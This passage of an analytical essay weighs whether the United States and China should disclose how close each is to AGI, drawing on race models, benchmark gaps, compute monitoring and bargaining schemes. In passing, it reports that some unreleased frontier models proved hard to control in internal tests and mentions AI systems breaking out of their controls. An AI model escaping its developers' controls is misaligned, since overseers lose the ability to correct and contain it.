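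Even a warning that both sides believe may not slow them down. In the early-warning model, laboratories can also get stuck demanding too much evidence before they act, because each fears losing its place in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", meaning accidents serious enough to alarm everyone but not to end the race. In a winner-takes-all race, such an accident changes little unless it leads to new rules, such as liability for damage, and in some circumstances it speeds up the race.

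Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are a little more hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries that have the same information and choose between normal and accelerated development. If both believe that the dangers of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to accelerate becomes more stable. A credible warning could help produce that shared belief. It would have to convince the laggard that the danger is greater without making the prize look much larger, which is difficult if the evidence is a demonstration of the new system's power.

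The leader could try to make its warning more believable by slowing down first, since a bluffing state would give up part of its lead by doing so. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one laboratory's restraint doesn't slow the others, because each still gains as much from speeding up. In an illustrative version of his model, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. The laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once, but that would mean sharing the technology, not just disclosing how far along they are.

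A leading state that wants its warning to slow the race therefore needs the trailing state to accept the same limits, and each must be able to check whether the other is keeping to them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that can observe each other's internal systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a joint slowdown more tempting.

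## What companies and intelligence services already reveal

Each government can already learn something about its rival's distance from AGI without an official disclosure. AI companies release models that anyone can test, publish measurements of their own progress and report to investors. Evaluators and journalists learn something of what happens inside the laboratories, and intelligence services photograph data centres and steal documents. A government considering disclosure therefore has to ask what its rival still doesn't know.

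### Released models

A company can do at least as much as its released models show. Judging by these models, the United States leads and China is close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, and found the open ones four months behind on average. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the national gap. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the same figure from Mozilla.

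Other estimates disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% by October. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, with Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

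A percentage gap is hard to convert into time, because a score 3% lower could mean a few weeks of work or half a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI's index makes the conversion easier, since the four-month gap in 2026 corresponded to 8 points. But the uncertainty range for a single model can be as wide as that gap. In the December 2025 data, the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran from about 149 to 157. An analyst could therefore rank the two countries correctly and still misjudge the gap between them by months.

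The choice of test can matter even more. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 test results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Analysts in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) talked of narrowing the gap within "weeks". A few days later, the American and British governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covered skills such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A defence ministry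 would probably care more about the cyber result than about Moonshot's tests.

Open weights let a foreign government settle such questions itself. American officials can download a Chinese model and run their own tests on it as often as they like, without asking its maker. They can also work out roughly how much computation it took to build. Epoch AI labels its estimates of the computation behind DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 "confident", its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative" and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 "unknown". Openness explains these labels better than nationality does, because the estimate for OpenAI's one open-weight model in the data is also "confident", while the one for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is "speculative".

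Distillation makes a laggard's models a less reliable guide to how far behind it is. A laboratory that trains partly on the outputs of American models can stay a few months behind them without being able to pass them. If American companies stopped releasing new models, the laboratory would have to find the next steps itself and might take much longer.

### Time horizons

The gap between two countries' models doesn't show how far either country is from AGI. The best-known evidence of that distance comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

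In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend holds, a laggard seven months behind the leader has a horizon about a quarter as long.

Officials could extrapolate this trend to a date for AGI, but they would first have to decide how long a task marks the threshold. Suppose one official chooses a working month and another a working year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that the doubling time barely changes under different methods, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The waits would then be:

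| Task length at the threshold | Horizon now 27 hours | Horizon really 62 hours | Horizon really 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 18 months | 27 months |

Measurement error moves the date by about four months either way. The choice of threshold moves it by about thirteen months, nearly twice the average gap between the two countries.

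The trend may also give too early a date, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Models also lag on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI doing real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, those gaps amount to about a year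 and a half, and Naam finds the difference growing.

### Models that companies hold back

METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns readers not to treat these figures as a complete record of the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Outsiders have seen some of what these systems can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

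The gap that matters to the two governments is between their best systems, released or not. If a state's reserve is the number of months by which its best internal system is ahead of its best released one, then

true gap = public gap + leader's reserve − laggard's reserve

Suppose the public gap is seven months, American companies have a reserve of five months, and Chinese companies have a reserve of one. The true gap is then eleven months. (The reserves are invented, because nobody has published a reliable figure for either country.) If the American companies then released nothing for a year while both sides kept up their pace, the Chinese models on the market would pass the American ones, and benchmarks would show China five months ahead, although it would still be eleven months behind.

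Chinese companies probably hold back fewer of their strong models, because releasing them quickly helps win customers from better-known rivals. A Chinese company could still keep its best system for the government's use, and outsiders couldn't tell from its open-weight releases.

### What companies want others to know

A government that wants to hide a lead needs its companies to play down their progress. Most have reason to publicise it, because investors fund their data centres and customers want the best model. They do protect their methods. They may also hold back a strong model because it is unsafe, as Mills describes, or because it is more useful to them as a research tool that competitors can't distil.

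METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these motives work in practice. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access and let them publish their main conclusions freely, but it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the published result was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A rival government deciding how long it can wait would want both that figure and the redacted evidence.

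The figure is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so a step that would have taken eighteen months at the old pace would take between six and fourteen. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so an American official who read every redacted page might not be able to narrow the range much or tell how far Anthropic is from AGI.

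Google's statements are harder still to interpret. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements could be true if AI contributes a great deal without yet changing the overall pace, or if something changed in the weeks between. Kavukcuoglu may also have been promoting the company, and an intelligence analyst in Beijing would have to guess which explanation is right.

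Securities filings should be more trustworthy, since investors can sue a company that misleads them, but they cover what investors want to know. Anthropic stated in an October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Google's experience suggests that such a figure reveals little about speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more relevant figure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

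Some companies now publish measurements they used to keep private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Rivals can extrapolate from its steady curve, but it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

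This leaves Washington with little control over what Beijing believes. It couldn't easily keep a lead secret while executives boast and employees talk to reporters, and ordering them to stop might also reveal the lead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Washington would also struggle to convince Beijing that AGI was still far off. If it declared that AGI was three years away, Beijing would weigh that against executives' claims that it has already arrived, and the officials making the declaration would themselves be relying on the companies' figures.

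### Chips, satellites and spies

Governments can also track the inputs to AI. Satellites show new data centres, cooling equipment and power lines, and trade records show roughly how many advanced chips a country has bought. To estimate from these how far along a country is, an analyst has to know how much computation a given capability needs, and outsiders have been getting this wrong. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

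A rough calculation shows how small such a project could be. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and perhaps 40 megawatts of power. An analyst could easily overlook a site that size among a large country's commercial data centres, particularly if inflated estimates had led them to look for something bigger.

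*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter on the post replies that the largest Claude models may well have used more computation. The final training run is also only part of the work, and Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource for AI research. A state would find it much harder to hide everything needed to discover a new method than to hide one training run that uses it.

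Jason Ross Arnold anticipated this difficulty in August 2025, in the AI Frontiers essay on MAIM, the theory that the threat of sabotage will deter a bid for AI dominance. The threat works only if each state can see what the other is doing, and Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it can. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts, faster than spies can report it. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some at several sites, and more in Europe. Finally, a spy measuring a rival's progress looks like one stealing its technology, so espionage can itself start a crisis.

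Arnold expects both false positives and false negatives. A state might see a threat that isn't there, as in his example of the Chinese cloud service, or American agencies might miss a new model architecture and fail to act before China had superintelligence. States would make both errors more likely by understating their progress to avoid sabotage. China has not understated its progress in public so far. Its state newspaper celebrates a shrinking gap, and its companies publish the tests they do best on. China might become more modest as it got closer to AGI.

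MAIM's creators recognized some of these problems. As Arnold reports, they want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, track leading scientists' work as well as where chips go, and set up communication and verification between rivals. They also hope AI will help with verification once development needs less computing power or spreads to more places. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive after the critical point has passed.

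Barnett and Scher (2025) take a middle position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think visibility is probably high for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A government could hardly maintain this visibility on purpose because, as they also point out, security would have to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough for rival states to see in.

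Kaplan's figures support Arnold's point about chips, but much of what Arnold thought states would need spies to learn has since become public, including the news that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A rival can now follow the general level of American AI quite well from published sources. However, MAIM requires a rival to identify the month in which a company took the last step to AGI, and that would still be a struggle.

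### Whose distance is easier to see

Arnold thinks espionage favours China. Security at American laboratories is lax, and an open society is easier to spy on, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Without open-weight models, this would leave Beijing much better informed than Washington.

Because of open-weight models, Washington probably knows more, on balance, about China's AI than Beijing knows about America's. American officials can test China's best released systems directly, and those are likely to be close to the best it has. They can't rule out a secret project, but export controls limit the chips available for one. Beijing knows that American companies have something much better than their public models, but can't tell from published sources whether it is three months ahead or a year. Chinese intelligence may have found out, but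 Washington can't assume that it has, or that its estimate is right.

More of the burden of disclosure therefore falls on the leader. China could add little by declaring what its models can do, but it would tell Washington more by accounting for its chips and showing that it has no separate state programme. The United States has more to reveal, because learning how much its companies are holding back could change China's estimate of how far the United States is from AGI by many months. Silence also protects the United States less than it would a leader nobody suspects, since Chinese officials can read about the withheld models in Axios. If AGI is still years away, Washington has good reason to show how limited those models are, but a demonstration can't prove this because it establishes only the minimum a model can do.

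Outside evaluators might be able to supply it. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Beijing might believe these evaluators more readily than it would believe the White House, particularly if they also published findings that embarrassed the company. They could vouch for an upper limit only if every leading American company gave them access and allowed them to publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

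## Exchanging disclosures at the same time

Because the United States has more to reveal than China, it will probably want something in return. China could offer reciprocal disclosure, in which both states disclose at the same time and on the same terms.

If one state goes first, its rival can take the information and give nothing back, or adjust its own answer. For example, if the leader says it is eighteen months from AGI, a laggard that had planned to say thirty may say twenty instead. A simultaneous exchange prevents this. The two governments could give sealed figures to a third country that opens them together, or admit each other's inspectors at the same hour. Either both states then disclose or neither does, which avoids the outcome that worried Sarah Kreps, where one state is open while its rival stays closed.

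Equal disclosures can affect the two states differently. If the United States proves that it is eighteen months from AGI and China proves that it is thirty months away, China learns how long it has to stop the Americans, while the United States learns that it can wait and concede less. Both also learn the size of the gap, which may change how careful they are about safety.

### Better off than under silence

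Each government will compare the exchange with what it would have if both stayed silent. It agrees only if

value of the exchange ≥ value of mutual silence

and this has to hold for both states separately. A large gain for one does not make up for a loss to the other unless some of the gain changes hands.

Suppose an exchange leaves the leader 4 worse off and the laggard 6 better off, compared with mutual silence. The leader's loss might come from a greater risk of sabotage. The laggard's gain might be the value of knowing its deadline, minus the leverage it gives up. Together they gain 2, but the leader refuses unless it receives at least 4 in return. The laggard would give up to 6, so any transfer between 4 and 6 leaves both at least as well off as under mutual silence. If the laggard has nothing to offer, or the leader doubts that it will deliver, they stay silent.

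The numbers could also have other signs. If the leader is years from AGI but its rival thinks the leader is close, the leader gains from proving the truth and might need no payment. The laggard might be the one to refuse if its data would show the leader which foreign parts the laggard can't replace.

### Agreeing before the ranking is clear

Now suppose a state does not yet know whether it will be the leader or the laggard, and puts its chance of being the leader at p. It expects to gain

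6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p

from the exchange, so it accepts if p is below 0.6. Its rival makes the same calculation with 1 − p. If they agree about the odds, both accept without payment only when each has between a 40% and a 60% chance of leading. At even odds each expects to gain 1. Once the ranking is known, the same exchange fails without a payment of at least 4.

This favours agreeing before it is clear which state leads. Even some remaining doubt reduces the payment that the likely leader would require. A state with an 80% chance of being the leader expects to lose 2, so it would accept a payment of 2 instead of 4.

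An early agreement still has to last until the exchange. The state that turns out to be ahead can avoid a loss of 4 by withdrawing before then, and its rival knows this. Signing early therefore helps only if that state would lose something significant by withdrawing, such as trade benefits that came with the deal.

States also know something about their own strength, which makes agreement harder because a rival's willingness to exchange is a sign that it is weak. Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each state knows only its own, and the exchange happens only if both accept. If states ignore what a rival's acceptance reveals, every state below 0.6 should accept. But a state at 0.5 would then be ahead of five in six of the rivals willing to exchange with it, so it drops out, as does every other state above 0.36. The same reasoning applies to the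 states that remain, and it repeats until none is willing to exchange.

In practice this is probably too pessimistic. A state that turns down an exchange also reveals something, because its rival will suspect that it is ahead. If that suspicion harms a strong state nearly as much as proof of its lead would, it loses little more by accepting.

The United States and China have probably missed the best moment for an agreement about AI in general, because Chinese models trail American ones by months and Washington presumably puts its chance of being ahead well above 60%. It is less clear who leads in technologies that neither has mastered, such as the robotics advances that Stokes thinks might lead to a surprise from China. The two governments might therefore find it easier to agree now to exchange results on tests that no system on either side can yet pass.

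### When a warning suits both sides

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation before it begins, and to let the other side monitor it. The agreement would only give each state warning of what its rival is about to do, without limiting either's progress.

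Daley argues that such warning plausibly suits both sides if they expect development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. Under those conditions, today's leader might be surprised later, so it would want warning too. But if a large enough lead can become permanent, warning weakens the leader's advantage, so the leader would have no incentive to join even though a laggard would welcome the warning.

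In the example above, the leader's loss of 4 therefore depends on how long it expects its lead to last. A leader that expects to be overtaken within a year gives up little by exchanging warnings. One that expects to dominate the world permanently would want far more than 4 in return, and a laggard with the same expectation might have nothing valuable enough to offer. Warnings are therefore hardest to get when both sides expect permanent dominance, which is also when the laggard needs them most urgently. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect whoever comes second, permanent dominance is less likely, but this makes exchange easier only if American leaders believe him.

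Even with a shared interest in warning, the two states would have to agree on how much proof to require. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from the science, Daley writes. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

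Daley expects AI to turn this kind of dispute into a loop:

1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave its rival less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use the doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

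Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security, and Daley adds that each attempt to fix one side can damage the other. AI speeds up this loop because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data, so better monitoring can make agreement harder. A series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to worry about what others will be able to infer with future systems from data it hands over today.

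The loop can end if both sides accept identical terms, because each government must then submit to whatever it demands, which discourages excessive demands. The United States realized this after proposing "anytime anywhere" inspections in the 1980s. Identical terms work less well if one side has many more secrets to protect, as the United States probably does in AI.

Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both sides to test the tools jointly before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

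His example covers computation, which is only a rough guide to distance from AGI. A reasoning model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without a new training run, and a threshold on training would miss this. Daley accepts that the states would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. He also points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the rival information but no warning.

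### Paying with restraint

A laggard that wants the leader to disclose may have little money or technology that the leader needs, but it can offer restraint instead. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares others.

In each period of their model, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery or an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes. The leader gets a guaranteed first place and fewer accidents, and the laggard gets steadily better technology without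 paying to develop it.

Whether both accept depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical case, winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, because it might win | Accepts |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Prefers to race, because it will probably win anyway |

Higher stakes can make a bargain possible. If Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the leader refuses at every gap, because it no longer fears the race enough to share anything. If ordinary AI has little value, a bargain is possible at any large enough gap, because a distant laggard has little reason to spend money on research. No gap allows a bargain if ordinary AI is very valuable. Companies in both countries now earn a great deal from ordinary AI and hope to earn much more, so the real race may be close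 to the range in which no bargain is possible.

Cash payments are less reliable in the model. A leader that paid its rival to stay out of the race would pull further ahead each year, until it no longer needed to pay. The laggard foresees this and may refuse from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal. Payments fail in the model because they buy restraint that has to continue for years, whereas the buyer of a single disclosure can pay at the moment of the exchange.

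Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can sometimes survive when the laggard can research in secret, or when it can't see what the leader has discovered. It is most robust to secret research when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. Such a bargain might therefore need less disclosure than Daley's. But the states in the main version of the model know the exact gap between them, while real states would have to estimate it to know whether a bargain was possible. A leader that learned it was further ahead than it thought might withdraw its offer, and a laggard that learned it was closer might decide to race.

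The historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let only five states keep nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the United States and the Soviet Union then revised the draft to promise other states access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the US government saw this as a trade, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Many countries that gave up the bomb were under an ally's nuclear protection, whereas China would be giving up a powerful technology to its main rival, which is much harder to accept.

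The American government is moving away from this kind of bargain. CNAS advises it not to let American technology aid Chinese AI, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips again. If the trailing state has to be given technology in return, the leading state's laws may prevent the exchange.

### Bands instead of dates

The states could reduce the downside of an exchange by disclosing less. Instead of giving a figure in months, each might say only whether it is less than one year, one to three years or more than three years from AGI. These bands and the distances below are illustrative. In each case, the laggard knows its own distance exactly.

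| True distances (leader, laggard) | What the laggard learns from exact figures | What it learns from bands |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 30 months | It is 16 months behind | It is somewhere between 18 months behind and 6 months ahead |
| 10 and 30 months | It is 20 months behind | It is 18 to 30 months behind, and the leader has less than a year to go |
| 35 and 37 months | It is 2 months behind | It is 1 to 25 months behind |

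Bands help the leader most in the first case, because the laggard can't tell that it is behind. In the second, the laggard still learns the alarming part. In the third, the bands make it seem that a nearly even race might be badly lopsided. Bands also suit rough estimates. If the choice of definition alone can move the date of AGI by a year, an exact figure would imply more precision than anyone has.

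Repeated reports can undo the protection. If a state reports every month and moves from "one to three years" to "less than one year", its rival learns that the state is almost exactly twelve months away. With yearly reports, the rival would learn only that the state is between zero and twelve months away. Less frequent reporting hides more but also delays warning.

A rough claim may also be easier to believe than an exact one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when two sides' interests conflict only partly, unproven claims can convey some information, but only roughly. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be any distance up to 60 months from AGI, and always wants its rival to think it is 6 months further away than it is. Nobody would believe an exact figure, because a leader at 10 months would say 16. But the leader can honestly say whether it is more or less than 18 months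 away. If it says "less", its rival assumes about 9 months, and if it says "more", about 39. A leader at 10 months wants its rival to believe 16, and 9 is closer to 16 than 39 is, so it truthfully says "less".

If a leader wanted to look 15 months further from AGI than it was, its rival would learn nothing even from a rough band. A leader that fears an attack has reason to exaggerate its distance by much more than 6 months, particularly when AGI is close. Unproven bands are therefore most useful while AGI is still some way off and neither side is very frightened. After that, the states would need evidence even for a rough claim.

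### Learning only who is ahead

Two states might also compare how far they are from AGI without revealing the distances. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed this in 1982 as the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other what they own. In a version with boxes, Alice and Bob each have between 1 and 10 million. Alice prepares ten closed boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and puts a note in each that reads "yes" if she has at least that many million and "no" if she has fewer. Bob, alone in the room, opens only the box that matches his own wealth, destroys the rest, and tells Alice the answer. He learns whether she has at least as much as he does, but not how much, and she never finds out which box he opened. Yao replaced the boxes with encrypted messages, and researchers later extended the idea to other calculations. Two governments could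 use this method to learn which is closer to AGI and nothing else.

Learning only which state is ahead may still provoke an attack. Suppose a state is 20 months from AGI and thinks its rival is equally likely to be any distance from AGI up to 60 months, which implies a 20% chance that the rival is within a year of it. If the comparison shows that the rival is ahead, the rival must be less than 20 months away, and the chance rises to 60%. A state that attacks when this chance passes 50%, as in the earlier example for leading states, would now attack. The leader would then be worse off than if both had stayed silent, even though it disclosed no date or technical detail.

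The states could choose a less dangerous question, such as whether both are more than two years from AGI. A "yes" would reassure both. But if the answer is "no", a state that knows it is more than two years away would learn that its rival isn't.

False inputs are a bigger problem. The encryption hides each state's figure from the other and can ensure that the computer compares the figures they entered, but it can't ensure that those figures are true. A leader 10 months from AGI could enter 40 and appear to be behind. A dishonest state could also work out its rival's real distance by entering a series of false ones, halving the range of possible values each time. Six comparisons are enough to find a whole number between 1 and 60, so the states would have to limit how often they ran the calculation.

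To prevent lying, each figure would have to come from something the other side can check. Chips might sign records of how much computation they have done, and zero-knowledge proofs can prove a statement about such records without revealing them. Neither method would cover hidden chips. Distance from AGI is a forecast, which no chip can record, and a government may sincerely believe a wrong one. Daley adds that a well-designed proof can limit what it reveals, but can't settle how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or who decides when the evidence is ambiguous.

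### The American and Chinese talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Expectations were low for the leaders' next meeting, in Washington later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too. But at the meeting the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the published texts are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence"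 where the Chinese text has "AI".

On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

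Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what this meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that view has reason to demand large concessions in return for anything that might shorten its lead.

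None of these commitments requires either state to disclose how close it is to AGI. The public statements also don't show whether either state has privately offered or refused to exchange this information.

Reports through the incident channel could still reveal something about how far along a state is. A state that reports a system breaking out of its controls also reveals that it has a system able to do so. The leader's incidents are likely to involve more advanced systems, so equal reporting duties would again disadvantage it more. With no published threshold for an alert, each government can decide what is serious enough to mention.

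The leader should give up less by sharing testing methods, because it can explain how to run a test without giving its own results. Even if the two governments disclose at the same time, they may not be measuring the same thing. If American and Chinese officials used the same tests, they could at least compare their later disclosures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

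## Disclosing in stages

If two states disclose everything simultaneously, each has already given away its own information by the time it can find out that the other sent nothing or a false figure. Phased disclosure limits this loss. The states divide the exchange into steps, and neither starts a new step until the other has completed the last one, so a state dealing with a cheat loses only one step's worth of information.

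### The gain from quitting

Smaller steps also make cheating less tempting. At any step, a state could accept its rival's disclosure, withhold its own and end the exchange. It will continue only if

δVₖ₊₁ ≥ gₖ

where gₖ is what it gains by stopping at step k, Vₖ₊₁ is what the rest of the exchange is worth to it from the next step onwards, and δ is again how much a payoff in the next period counts today.

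Suppose disclosing everything would lower each state's payoff by 6. In a single exchange, a state that cheats avoids this loss but gives up any benefits that would have followed, such as better trade terms. If δ is 0.9, honesty is the better choice only if those later benefits are worth at least 6.7. If the states split the exchange into four equal steps, a state that cheats avoids a loss of only 1.5 at each step, and later benefits of 1.7 are enough to keep both honest.

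With no later benefits, the exchange fails however finely the states divide it. A state avoids a loss of 1.5 by withholding its last disclosure and forfeits nothing later. Its rival expects this and withholds too, which in effect makes the third step the last one. The same reasoning then rules out the third step, the second and the first. To prevent this, the states could make the last disclosure harmless to the giver, so that nobody gains by withholding it. For example, if the giver loses nothing by it and the recipient gains 1, the exchange can work even if the giver loses up to 0.9 on the disclosure before it. Otherwise the states need some benefit that continues after the last step and ends if either cheats.

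Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (2013) finds that states which care a lot about the future can enforce a deal more easily but have more reason to bargain hard and delay agreement. American and Chinese officials might spend a long time arguing about who discloses what at each step while both countries get closer to AGI.

### Starting small

The economist Joel Watson has studied how partners who distrust each other can begin to cooperate. In his paper *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners begin with low stakes and raise them over time. If both would gain from lasting cooperation, they can achieve it this way, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Watson gives arms reduction as an example in a summary of his research. A single huge cut would be disastrous for a country whose rival cheated, so countries usually reach agreements in phases.

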